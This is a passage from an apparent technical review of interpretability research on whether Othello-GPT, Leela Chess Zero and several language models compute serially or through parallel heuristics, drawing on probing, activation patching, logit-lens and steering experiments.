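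The colours are harder. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule about A4 and the three squares below it, B4, C4 and D4:

If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

The discs become "theirs" because the player who has just moved is now the opponent. The rule depends on a neuron called L1N421, neuron 421 in layer 1, where the first layer is layer 0. It works as follows:

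1. When someone plays A4, a neuron in layer 0 that detects this move pushes L1N421 to activate.
2. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry information about whether B4 has already been played. If it hasn't, another neuron, L0N377, activates and blocks L1N421.
3. If L1N421 activates, it shifts the stored colours of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The rule is often wrong, because a move at A4 may flip discs in other directions and none in this column. In 13 of the 50 games examined, B4 or C4 did not end up as "theirs". In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, both were occupied but at least one was "mine", and the neuron activated anyway. Later layers corrected this error by layer 4 in every case.

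Even when the rule is right, it explains only part of the change in a square's stored colour. In the first game, the stored colour of C4 changed from undecided to "theirs" between layers 0 and 1. L1N421 contributed about 37 percent of that change, and the A4 move accounted for about 60 percent of the neuron's activation, so the rule explains roughly 22 percent of the change (0.37 × 0.60). Two other neurons that push squares in this column towards "theirs" contributed another 30 percent. The note proposes that the whole board comes from many such rules, but does not test this.

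### From the board to legal moves

Lin and colleagues also studied how the model gets from the board to its predictions. A move is legal if the square is empty and, in at least one direction, a line of opposing discs leads to one of the player's own. They counted 1,036 patterns of squares across the board that satisfy this rule. They found 610 neurons that each detect, with an F1 score above 0.99, a group of patterns that make the same move legal.

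| Neurons included | Patterns covered |
|---|---|
| Layers 4 to 6, patterns for a single move only, F1 above 0.99 | 75.2% |
| All neurons, F1 above 0.9 | 90.6% |

Removing one of these neurons from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percent and barely affected other moves. Removing one from layer 7, the last layer, raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 percent. The layer 7 neurons seem to suppress moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities, since moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones.

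This is good evidence for parallel computation, but not necessarily for heuristics. A complete set of exact detectors for all 1,036 patterns would be a correct algorithm for finding legal moves, even if its description were long. The neurons are heuristics only to the extent that they miss cases or make mistakes that other neurons correct.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Trees with at most four questions per prediction explained more than 70 percent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Replacing rule-based neurons with their trees' predictions preserved most of the model's accuracy, while replacing them with their average activations reduced it sharply.

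They then removed the neurons that their trees linked to one pattern for a given move. The table compares positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did.

| Effect on the move, averaged over 60 squares | Matching pattern | Different pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below a tenth of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |

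The neurons behave as the trees predict, but in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without those neurons. Singh and colleagues conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms. The trees also take the correct board as input, and they best describe neurons in layers 5 and 6, where the model turns the board into moves. The trees are therefore much weaker evidence about how earlier layers compute the board, which is where the serial question arises.

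The model may not always need the full board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg compared the first layer where probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer where the logit lens gave all the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The trend held when they required only 90 percent of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Yet editing the model's board state late in the game still changed its predictions, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. The model probably combines the board with simpler shortcuts, so a successful edit doesn't show that it relies on the board alone.

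### Many heuristics or one algorithm?

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent heuristics. The A4 rule applies to only one place on the board, whereas a general rule for flipping discs would apply to the same pattern anywhere. It also makes mistakes that other parts of the model have to correct. For many squares, the colour signal read by a probe rises and falls repeatedly across layers 0 to 4, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were adding and removing evidence. However, the researchers used a probe trained on layer 6 for all layers, and they note that a separate probe for each layer might have given somewhat different results.

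Heuristics could also explain why the model still makes rare errors that a correct algorithm would not. But Lin and colleagues do not rule out that the model also uses a short, general algorithm. They describe one rule for colours in detail, and a network with 25 million parameters is large enough to contain both heuristics and such an algorithm.

The main counter-evidence comes from *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025). Maar defined a family of flipping rules, each with an end square, a direction and a number of discs to flip, and looked for neurons that followed them. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the others with their average activations. Keeping these neurons predicted the model's flips no better than replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons remained. Maar calls this mild evidence against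 the heuristics account, because the test covered only one family of rules and may have contained a bug. The looser idea, that many overlapping neurons each contribute a little, could still be true.

Maar also found a more general mechanism. Attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves where the disc flipped. In one example, the model had the wrong colour for D3 at the previous move and corrected it by copying from three moves back, when the disc had flipped. A simplified version of this mechanism was 82 percent accurate at predicting the colours that the attention layers wrote. The same procedure works across much of the board, so it looks less like a collection of unrelated local rules.

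*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) provides some indirect support for copying. It traces how different parts of the training signal shaped the model's features for squares that don't affect the next legal move. The signal from later moves helped create these features, while the signal from the immediate next move had no clear effect. The model therefore seems to learn them partly because later positions can use the information. Sharing weights across positions contributed even more, because a circuit that is useful at one move also runs at the others.

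Copying from earlier positions could be part of a serial process. Maar found that in each layer the board is very accurate up to some move and then becomes less so. A serial algorithm would produce a boundary like this and move it later in the game with each layer, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' looped transformers. But later boards also depend on more flips, so a collection of heuristics might need more layers to get them right. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could measure how many moves the boundary advances per layer and test whether corrupting one board makes the following boards less accurate.

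### Eight layers for sixty moves

A serial algorithm that processes one move per layer could compute only about the first eight boards of a game in an eight-layer model. Probes read the board accurately over whole games, so the model must use a different method for most moves.

A commenter on the 2024 study explained why using earlier boards doesn't remove this limit. Suppose the model finishes each board at layer 5. The finished board after move 19 can then be used only from layer 6, which is too late for computing the board after move 20, so the model has to work from incomplete boards. A separate component that computes all flips exactly would have the same problem, because it would need its own earlier results as input. Partial rules that are probably right, followed by corrections, may therefore be close to the best available solution.

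This argument does not exclude every structured alternative. An associative scan could combine 60 moves in six rounds, which would fit into eight layers. But the scan would have to represent what a sequence of moves does to every possible starting board. Any sequence of permutations of five objects combines into one of only 120 permutations. Othello has far more possible boards, and there is no known way to summarize the effect of a sequence of moves as compactly. A scan that tracked only common situations would be a kind of heuristic.

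Very small models are further evidence that good play doesn't require a serial update. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu's *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head can play Othello, although such a model can't pass an updated board from one move to the next. Singh and colleagues add that these tiny models contain a linear representation of the board, which becomes stronger as models get deeper. The extra layers could be adding corrections, longer chains or both.

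### Detecting broken rules

A model with a readable board may also break the rules in unfamiliar situations. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recount that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games after researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. It also treated identical boards differently depending on the moves that led to them. The version trained on random games had neither problem.

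Cao and colleagues studied the version trained on random games and had it generate 1,000 games, 885 of which contained no illegal moves. They then inserted illegal moves of three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to trap any opposing discs, and making a move legal only for the opponent. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, which also identified the kind of violation, was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

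Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the layer-5 activations shift from one move to the next, relative to the usual shift at that point in a game. Illegal moves tend to produce smaller shifts. The detector reached an AUROC of about 0.68, or 0.75 on features from a sparse autoencoder. They describe these results as correlations and leave causal tests to future work.

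Activations in the same layer can't use one another, so the shift between moves is not a step in the model's computation. The study shows how the stored board changes during a game, but not whether the model gets from one board to the next serially. The difficulty of detecting a violation also doesn't show how hard the relevant information is to compute. Playing on an occupied square was the hardest violation for both the second probe and the detector to recognise, although Othello-GPT needs only about one layer to compute which squares are occupied.

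## Chess: look-ahead that is present but does not always decide the move

Unlike Othello-GPT, which only has to predict legal moves, a chess network has to pick good ones, and some moves are good only because of what they make possible two or three turns later. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs that a network works out these later consequences internally. The paper studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves.

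Jenner and colleagues left out the search program and used only the policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass. A slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14) and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and any square can attend to any other. The score of a move depends only on the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved.

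### What is known about a puzzle

A Lichess puzzle has one winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move.

Researchers therefore know the correct answer, the line that justifies it and the board after every move, but not whether the network computes that line. An experienced player may recognise the pattern and play the knight move at once, and a network could learn the same shortcut. If the network computes some other line, researchers can't tell from the puzzle which one to look for. Jenner and colleagues therefore kept only puzzles that Leela solves.

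### Filtering with a weaker network

They also wanted puzzles that simple heuristics can't solve. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept those where a network of only 390,000 parameters gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10 percent and Leela gave each at least 50 percent. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the line was nearly forced. This left 22,500 puzzles.

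The small network had a second use in preparing corrupted positions for activation patching. A random change to the board often spoils the best move for an obvious reason, such as a new pawn that attacks the landing square. Patching would then find any component that detects the pawn. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred variants of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept a variant only if it met these conditions:

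- Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10 percent.
- The small network's log odds for that move, ln(p/(1 − p)), fell by no more than 0.2.
- Leela did not rate the new position as much better for the player, which would suggest that some other move had simply become very attractive.

They used the remaining variant that changed the small network's move probabilities least. Corrupting the position therefore changes Leela's output significantly but barely changes the small network's.

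The filter excludes the small network's heuristics well, but it can't exclude heuristics in general. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and could have learned many rarer patterns. The filter also selects for sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there.

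### Evidence for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues first patched one square at a time, copying its vector from the corrupted run into the original one. The altered square mattered most in early layers and the first move's landing square in late layers, as expected. In between, the third move's landing square became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to its probability falling from 50 to 13 percent. Among all squares except these three, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

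They then looked for the attention heads that carry this information. L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. It often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. Setting just the entry for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

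Another 78 of the network's 360 heads attend mainly to squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach. If the third move is a rook move to h4, rook heads could compute which squares the rook would attack from there. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the type of piece making that move, but left the connection to its starting square intact. In 60 percent of puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

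Finally, they trained a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of squares instead of reading one vector. Given the first move's landing square t₁, it scores each square y as a candidate for the third move's landing square:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

Here h is a square's activation vector, and U, V and c are learned. The probe reached 92 percent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 percent on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. This gap shows that the probe depends on something the network learned, but the network may not have already chosen the third move. A trained network also represents attacks and threats, and the probe might compute a nearly forced move from those.

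All the effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those puzzles, removing the key entry in L12H12 had less effect than removing the other 4,095 entries. This head may therefore contribute to look-ahead mainly in positions where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves and grouped puzzles by which moves share a landing square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on another, while in a 123 puzzle all three squares differ.

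The fifth move's landing square mattered in most groups, but the effect ranged from strong in 11223 puzzles to barely visible in 11233 puzzles. The seventh move seemed close to the limit of what the network represents, since patching its square had only a small effect and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. The same local patterns predicted the size of the effect at different points in a line. For example, if the opponent captured the player's piece and the next move landed elsewhere, that next move tended to matter more, whether it was the third or the fifth. Cruz also found that L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in other lines.

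Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether Leela uses search, their term for comparing several lines. Cruz found about 600 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and confidently predicted how each line would continue. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Comparing the two lines would produce this effect, but the groups of puzzles were small (36 to 111 each).

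Neither study found a clear patching effect for the opponent's moves when they landed on different squares from the player's moves, although Cruz's probes could decode them. This is surprising if the network plays through the line, because the third move depends on the opponent's reply. But patching may not detect the reply's role. If the patch removes the opponent's best reply from the calculation, the player's first move looks no worse, so its probability need not fall.

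### Correct moves that disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They wanted to use the logit lens to see which move the network would choose after each layer, but Leela's architecture makes this difficult. Most current language models normalise the input to each component and leave the residual stream itself alone. Leela normalises the stream after every addition:

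h_new = LayerNorm(αh + F(h))

where F is an attention or MLP component and α a constant. A vector from layer 8 has therefore not gone through the later rescalings that the output layer expects. Sandmann and colleagues passed it through all the remaining normalisations but set the outputs of the remaining attention and MLP components to zero, along with the constant offsets in the normalisations. They then applied the policy network's output layer to all 64 squares. They avoided the tuned lens, which would have tended to hide the disagreements with the final output that they wanted to find.

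This lens shows candidate first moves, not the moves that would follow, so its readings at successive layers are not steps in a calculation. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a capture, then a check, then a rook move, and finally the correct knight sacrifice. Moves chosen with the lens became stronger in later layers. Their rating rose slowly to 1,117 at layer 11, then to 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 at the output.

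In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in some earlier layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one of them, a winning rook sacrifice had a probability of 88 percent after layer 10 but only 12 percent in the output, where two safer rook moves ranked above it. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required that Leela find the rest of the line in each forgotten puzzle when given the correct first move.

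They repeated all three tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns:

- The third move's landing square again had an unusually large patching effect in the middle and late layers, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles.
- Removing the key entry in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. In 61.6 percent, it had a larger effect than removing all the other entries.
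- The bilinear probe found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on their solved puzzles.

### Steering towards riskier moves

In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention component, so the final MLP must have displaced it. The correct first moves were mostly checks and captures, and 87.3 percent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. In 68.3 percent of cases, Leela chose a quiet move instead.

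Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. They used an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, to score how each legal move m changes a quantity c, such as the safety of the player's king, and averaged these changes using the probabilities π from each layer:

preference for c = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

If a layer gives 70 percent probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30 percent to one that reduces it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Late layers increasingly favoured the player's own safety over threats against the opponent.

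To test whether this shift causes the errors, they used positions from ordinary games to calculate which direction in the activations changes such a preference, then pushed the activations along it. The best intervention, at layer 13, put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With settings chosen on other puzzles, it recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

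This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. But with the intervention, Leela also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer, so the intervention does more than recover solutions that Leela had already found at some layer. Making aggressive moves more likely will often help in puzzles, because the answer is usually aggressive. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the steering directions only encoded types of move, such as captures and checks. Move types explained part of the effect, but the directions related to threats and to the opponent's king worked better than move types alone would predict.

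The training objective doesn't explain the errors. Leela's policy learns to predict how often the engine's search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move. The preference for safety probably helps in positions common in training. Reading the answer after layer 13 would recover 43.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles but lose 23.3 percent of the much larger set of solved puzzles.

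### Does the algorithm decide the move?

The forgotten puzzles show that an algorithm can influence a network's output without deciding it. In one forgotten checkmate, removing the L12H12 entry lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. This is a fall of 1.79 in log odds, almost as large as the average effect of patching the third move's square in solved puzzles. Yet Leela would not have played the correct move even with the entry intact. To claim that an algorithm produces a behaviour, researchers therefore need to show that the final choice depends on it, and to measure what competes with it. Likewise, a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the algorithm is missing.

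Sandmann and colleagues go further and conclude that look-ahead computes the correct solution before the late layers override it, but the evidence for this is more mixed. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, then removed attention entries and checked how often the move lost first place.

| Entries removed | Correct move lost first place |
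|---|---|
| Third-to-first-move entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Most-attended other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| Third-to-first-move entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |

Look-ahead clearly helped to put the correct move first in many of these puzzles. The figures are lower bounds because information can also travel by other routes, but in more than half of the puzzles the move stayed first without either connection. Some correct moves may have ranked first for simpler reasons. In one forgotten puzzle, the winning queen sacrifice, a capture with check, had a probability of 62.9 percent after layer 0, before the network could have calculated much. Early layers favour captures and most of the correct moves are captures, so the lens will sometimes show the correct move just because it is a capture.

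Leela's estimate of who will win also provides little evidence that it finished the calculation. In forgotten puzzles, its estimate of the player's winning chance averaged 21.6 percent before the correct move was played and 75.6 percent after. However, this estimate comes from the last layer, so whatever displaces the correct move could also lower the estimate.

Errors of this kind can also occur in short lines. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a position in which a newer Leela network assigned a probability of 28.8 percent to an immediate checkmate and 35.8 percent to a pawn capture. They traced this preference to features that overvalued the defensive role of one of White's pawns.

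### Serial search or familiar patterns?

These results don't establish that Leela searches serially. It has enough layers to do so, about two for each move in a seven-move line. But it could also recognise a whole line as one familiar pattern. Features for "knight sacrifice on g6, then rook mate on h4" could mark both squares at once. The third move would still be readable, patching its square would still change the answer, and attention could pass the information to the first move's square. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

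Some details fit poorly with a calculation that works backwards one move at a time. In some puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first move's, without going through the third. In puzzles of type 11223, it also carries information from the fifth move's square to the third's, but both transfers happen in the same layer, so neither can use the other's result. The network could still have worked through the moves in order in earlier layers. Lin and colleagues found that the pathways for different candidate moves are largely parallel, but each pathway could be serial.

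The best test would measure how depth changes with the length of the line, and what happens when researchers alter a move in the middle. The two explanations predict different results:

| Measurement | Serial search | Recognition of whole lines |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where the third, fifth and seventh moves first become readable | Later for each successive move | About the same for all three |
| Layer where the first move is settled | Later for longer lines | Depends on how familiar the pattern is |
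| Replacing the stored third move with another possible one | The stored fifth move changes to the best follow-up on this board | The fifth move stays the same or comes from another familiar pattern |

The puzzles would have to be equally difficult and equally familiar at every length, because harder puzzles may take more layers for other reasons. The replacement test is the most informative, because it checks whether a later step uses the result of an earlier one. It is the chess equivalent of swapping states between two cycles and looking for a composed answer.

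*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) comes closest to measuring how layer depth varies with line length. The study used Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as input. Litman removed each attention head in turn and calculated the average layer of the heads that affected a move, weighted by the size of their effects. As the skill rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved deeper for every kind of move tested, including blunders. For puzzle solutions, Litman subtracted the shift of the best other move in the same position. The remaining shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping confidence intervals.

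The depth of a serial search that looked further ahead as skill increased might shift more for longer checkmates. These figures measure only how depth changes with skill, so checkmates in three could use later layers than checkmates in one at every skill rating and still show the same shift. The same ablations could provide a more useful measurement, the average depth for each length of checkmate at a fixed rating.

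## Applying the methods to large language models

Leela only plays chess, whereas a large language model does thousands of tasks with the same weights, and few of those tasks have a list of correct intermediate states. Researchers still use probes, patching and the logit lens to decide whether language models reason in steps or take a shortcut. The reliability of their conclusions depends on how the test models differ from large language models.

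### What changes in a large model

At least four differences could undermine a method that works on a test model.

| In a large language model | Methods most at risk | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks share the same components | Activation patching, circuit discovery | A component's role on the chosen prompts is not its role elsewhere |
| Features share directions | Probes, edits along one direction | The probe reads a correlated feature, or the edit leaves some of the information in place |
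| Several routes each suffice | Patching or removing one component at a time | A route that matters looks useless |
| Nobody knows the intermediate states | Probes, logit lens | Researchers look for the wrong steps |

Overlap and redundancy can make a causal test fail without any sign that something went wrong. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports an experiment in which removing a single direction from the activations seemed to have no effect, but the effect appeared when the researchers removed ten.

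The lack of known states is probably the most serious problem in testing whether language models compute serially. Suppose a model has to name the currency of the country shaped like a boot. It could first identify Italy and then recall the currency, or it could recall the answer from having seen the riddle in training. If a probe for "Italy" fails, the model may have skipped that step, or it may have represented Italy in a form the probe can't read. Sesodia and colleagues give the lack of ground truth in natural text as one reason earlier studies had not settled whether looped models run a step-by-step algorithm.

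Researchers partly avoid this problem by writing artificial tasks in ordinary language, so that they can calculate every intermediate state.

### Objects in boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses stories about seven boxes. Each story gives the contents of the boxes, lists operations that add, remove or move objects, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". Most of the paper's results come from CodeLlama-13B, a language model with extra training on code.

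A model that updates its picture of the world as it reads should know the contents of every box by the end. To test this, they trained linear probes on the last word of the prompt. One set of probes predicted which box each of 100 possible objects was in, and another predicted only whether each object was in the box in question. These are the approximate accuracies for objects that the story mentions:

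| Probe | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Location of each object among all boxes | Below 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Presence in the box in question | Near 0.9 | 0.5 |

The model could still work through the operations on that one box, layer by layer, after reading the question. If so, probes for the box's earlier contents should reach their highest accuracy in earlier layers than probes for its final contents. Instead, the probes could read both at about the same layers. They read the earlier contents less accurately, as one would expect if they were detecting the overlap between the earlier and final contents. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel at the last word.

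Linear probes can miss a chain that a model stores elsewhere or in another form, so these results alone would be modest evidence. The study's experiments on how the model removes objects are much more convincing. Tang and colleagues found that an operation such as removing a jar from Box 2 leaves a "removed" tag on two words of the story, the object and the box number. When they erased the tag at the object, the model went back to naming the jar. Erasing it at the box number made no difference, although a probe could read it there. The tag that the model uses therefore marks the jar as removed without specifying which box it was in.

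This shortcut always works in the original stories, because each object exists only once. It should fail in stories where the box matters, so Tang and colleagues wrote 300 such stories for each of three situations. The table shows how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The story removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
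| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the story removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The story removes an object and then puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in a single layer corrected 59 to 74 percent of the errors in the first two situations. In the third, it corrected only 24 percent of CodeLlama's errors, probably because the model also has to identify which operation came last. The larger model almost never failed in that situation, so it must somehow account for the order.

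The findings seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose fine-tuned Pythia models combined permutations over several layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that the tasks explain the difference, because the operations in their box stories name the objects they affect. They call their task fundamentally sequential, but if every operation names its object, that object's final location depends only on the last valid operation that mentions it. A model can look this up without computing any earlier state of the world. It can't do the same when composing permutations, because each permutation acts on the result of the earlier ones. The box stories therefore show that CodeLlama uses a parallel method when a simple one exists, but they provide little evidence of what it would do otherwise.

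### Family relations and the use of depth

Chains of family relations require composition. In one story from Curth and colleagues, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. They generated 100 stories for each chain length from 2 to 10 relations and tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. The answer is always a single word, such as "daughter", so the whole computation has to fit into one forward pass.

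If a model composes relations in sequence, longer chains should need more layers. Curth and colleagues used the logit lens and found this pattern in some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In these models, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. In most of the smaller models, the answer began to emerge at the same layer for every chain length, and accuracy was poor throughout.

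The lens also showed that judging a model only by its output can miss correct answers found at earlier layers, as with Leela's forgotten puzzles. On the longest chains, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct answer first up to 50 percent of the time at intermediate layers but only 10 percent of the time at the end, where it often ranked a blank line to fill in above the answer. Curth and colleagues suspect that its later training had accustomed it to a different prompt format.

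Patching gave a less clear result. For longer chains, information about a relation spread to later words in earlier layers. It also reached the final word earlier on average, but not in more varied stories. Using more layers to mix information is compatible with a chain, a scan, or a larger set of rules.

The stories limit what the patching can show. In the main experiment, all the relations were "brother" or "sister", and the researchers changed one of them to a parent, uncle or aunt, which changed the correct answer from a sibling to an uncle or aunt. To tell these answers apart, a model only has to detect whether any relation in the story is not a sibling, which attention can do in one wide step. Even the varied stories can contain more relations than the steps needed to solve them. For example, one chain runs from Kenneth to his wife, her son, that man's son, and then two brothers in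 turn. The last two links don't change the answer, because a grandson's brother is also a grandson.

Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. They updated all the weights in some models, and in others used LoRA to make small adjustments to only the weights in the attention layers.

| | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Solves new stories of familiar length | Yes | Yes |
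| Answer emerges later for longer chains | Little evidence | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Handles chains of 11 to 15 relations | Yes | Less well |
| Keeps its general language ability | Yes | No |

Models that must preserve other abilities therefore seem to have fewer layers available for a single task. The LoRA models reserved the early layers for processing the words themselves, while the fully fine-tuned models used nearly all their layers to combine relations. A small network that uses every layer for one chain may thus do more serial computation than a language model of the same depth would.

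The fine-tuned models also show that two patching swaps at the same place can give different impressions of when a model uses a relation. When the researchers restored "brother" in a story altered to say "uncle", the answer recovered much less often than when they made the reverse swap. The models attended more to "uncle" and had already copied it to later words, so correcting the original word came too late.

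Neither the lens nor patching was used to test for the partial results, such as "son" and "grandson" in the example above. The later answers for longer chains suggest that the computation may be serial, but short chains are also more common in ordinary text, so familiarity could explain the delay instead.

### Predicting what a hidden process will do next

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared several candidate algorithms on a task with a known serial solution. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between states nobody can see and emits a visible symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol:

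beliefₜ ∝ B(oₜ) · beliefₜ₋₁

where B(oₜ) is a matrix that depends on the symbol just seen. Suppose there are two states, each of which persists with probability 0.9. State A emits "a" 80 percent of the time and otherwise "b", and state B does the opposite. Starting from even odds, the sequence a, a, b gives beliefs in state A of 80, 92 and 56 percent. An observer who looked only at the final "b" would put the belief at 20 percent.

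Each update depends on the one before it, but a model does not have to apply them one at a time. It can multiply the matrices in pairs, as in a scan, or predict from only the last n symbols. The second method, called an n-gram predictor, needs no intermediate beliefs, and all its parts can run in parallel.

Dai and colleagues first trained a small transformer, with one layer and one attention head, on a single process with three hidden states. The transformer learned an n-gram predictor. Attention collected the recent symbols, and the learned output weights nearly matched the theoretical ones for a window of eight. The choice of network made this match likely, because the researchers had looked for the smallest transformer that could do the task, and one layer leaves no room for a long chain of belief updates.

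The next test used 12 pretrained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and 75 processes. The models saw only a stream of symbols and received no further training. Their predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the stream got longer, but no single candidate algorithm matched the models' predictions across all the processes. Behaviour alone could rule out some candidates but could not identify the algorithm a model used.

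To look inside Qwen-3-1.7B, Dai and colleagues trained probes to read the quantities that each algorithm would compute. They then patched the activations so that the probe would read the value from a different sequence. The two tests often disagreed:

- In a slow, noisy process, where a long history matters, the correct belief was readable in the first three layers. Patching there failed to change the prediction, even when the researchers replaced the entire vector.
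- The prediction based on the last symbol alone was easy to read in every case. Patching it had almost no effect in the noisy process but a strong effect in a process where the last symbol nearly reveals the state.
- The n-gram quantities had the strongest effect overall.

Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations based on a limited window rather than ideal step-by-step inference. The patching results support this, whereas from probes alone one could have concluded that the model tracks the ideal belief from its earliest layers. But patching can't fully separate the candidate explanations, because a belief and a good n-gram prediction rise and fall together on most sequences, so a patch that changes one will usually change the other.

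In OLMo-2-1B, the ideal belief was also easy to read, but no patch worked, not even replacing the whole vector. Dai and colleagues count this as another case of information that the model doesn't use. However, they scored patches against the ideal prediction, and the model was poor at the task. Replacing the whole vector in the last layer makes the model give the prediction it would have given for the other sequence, so a failure there mostly confirms that the model's predictions are poor, without showing what it computes instead.

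### Huginn and two-step questions

Huginn is a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers called the coda. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for step-by-step reasoning in this model by giving it arithmetic questions such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6. When it repeated the block 16 times, Huginn answered only 19 percent of 2,000 such questions correctly. For the main analysis, they selected 67 correctly answered questions in which every result was a single digit and the intermediate and final results differed.

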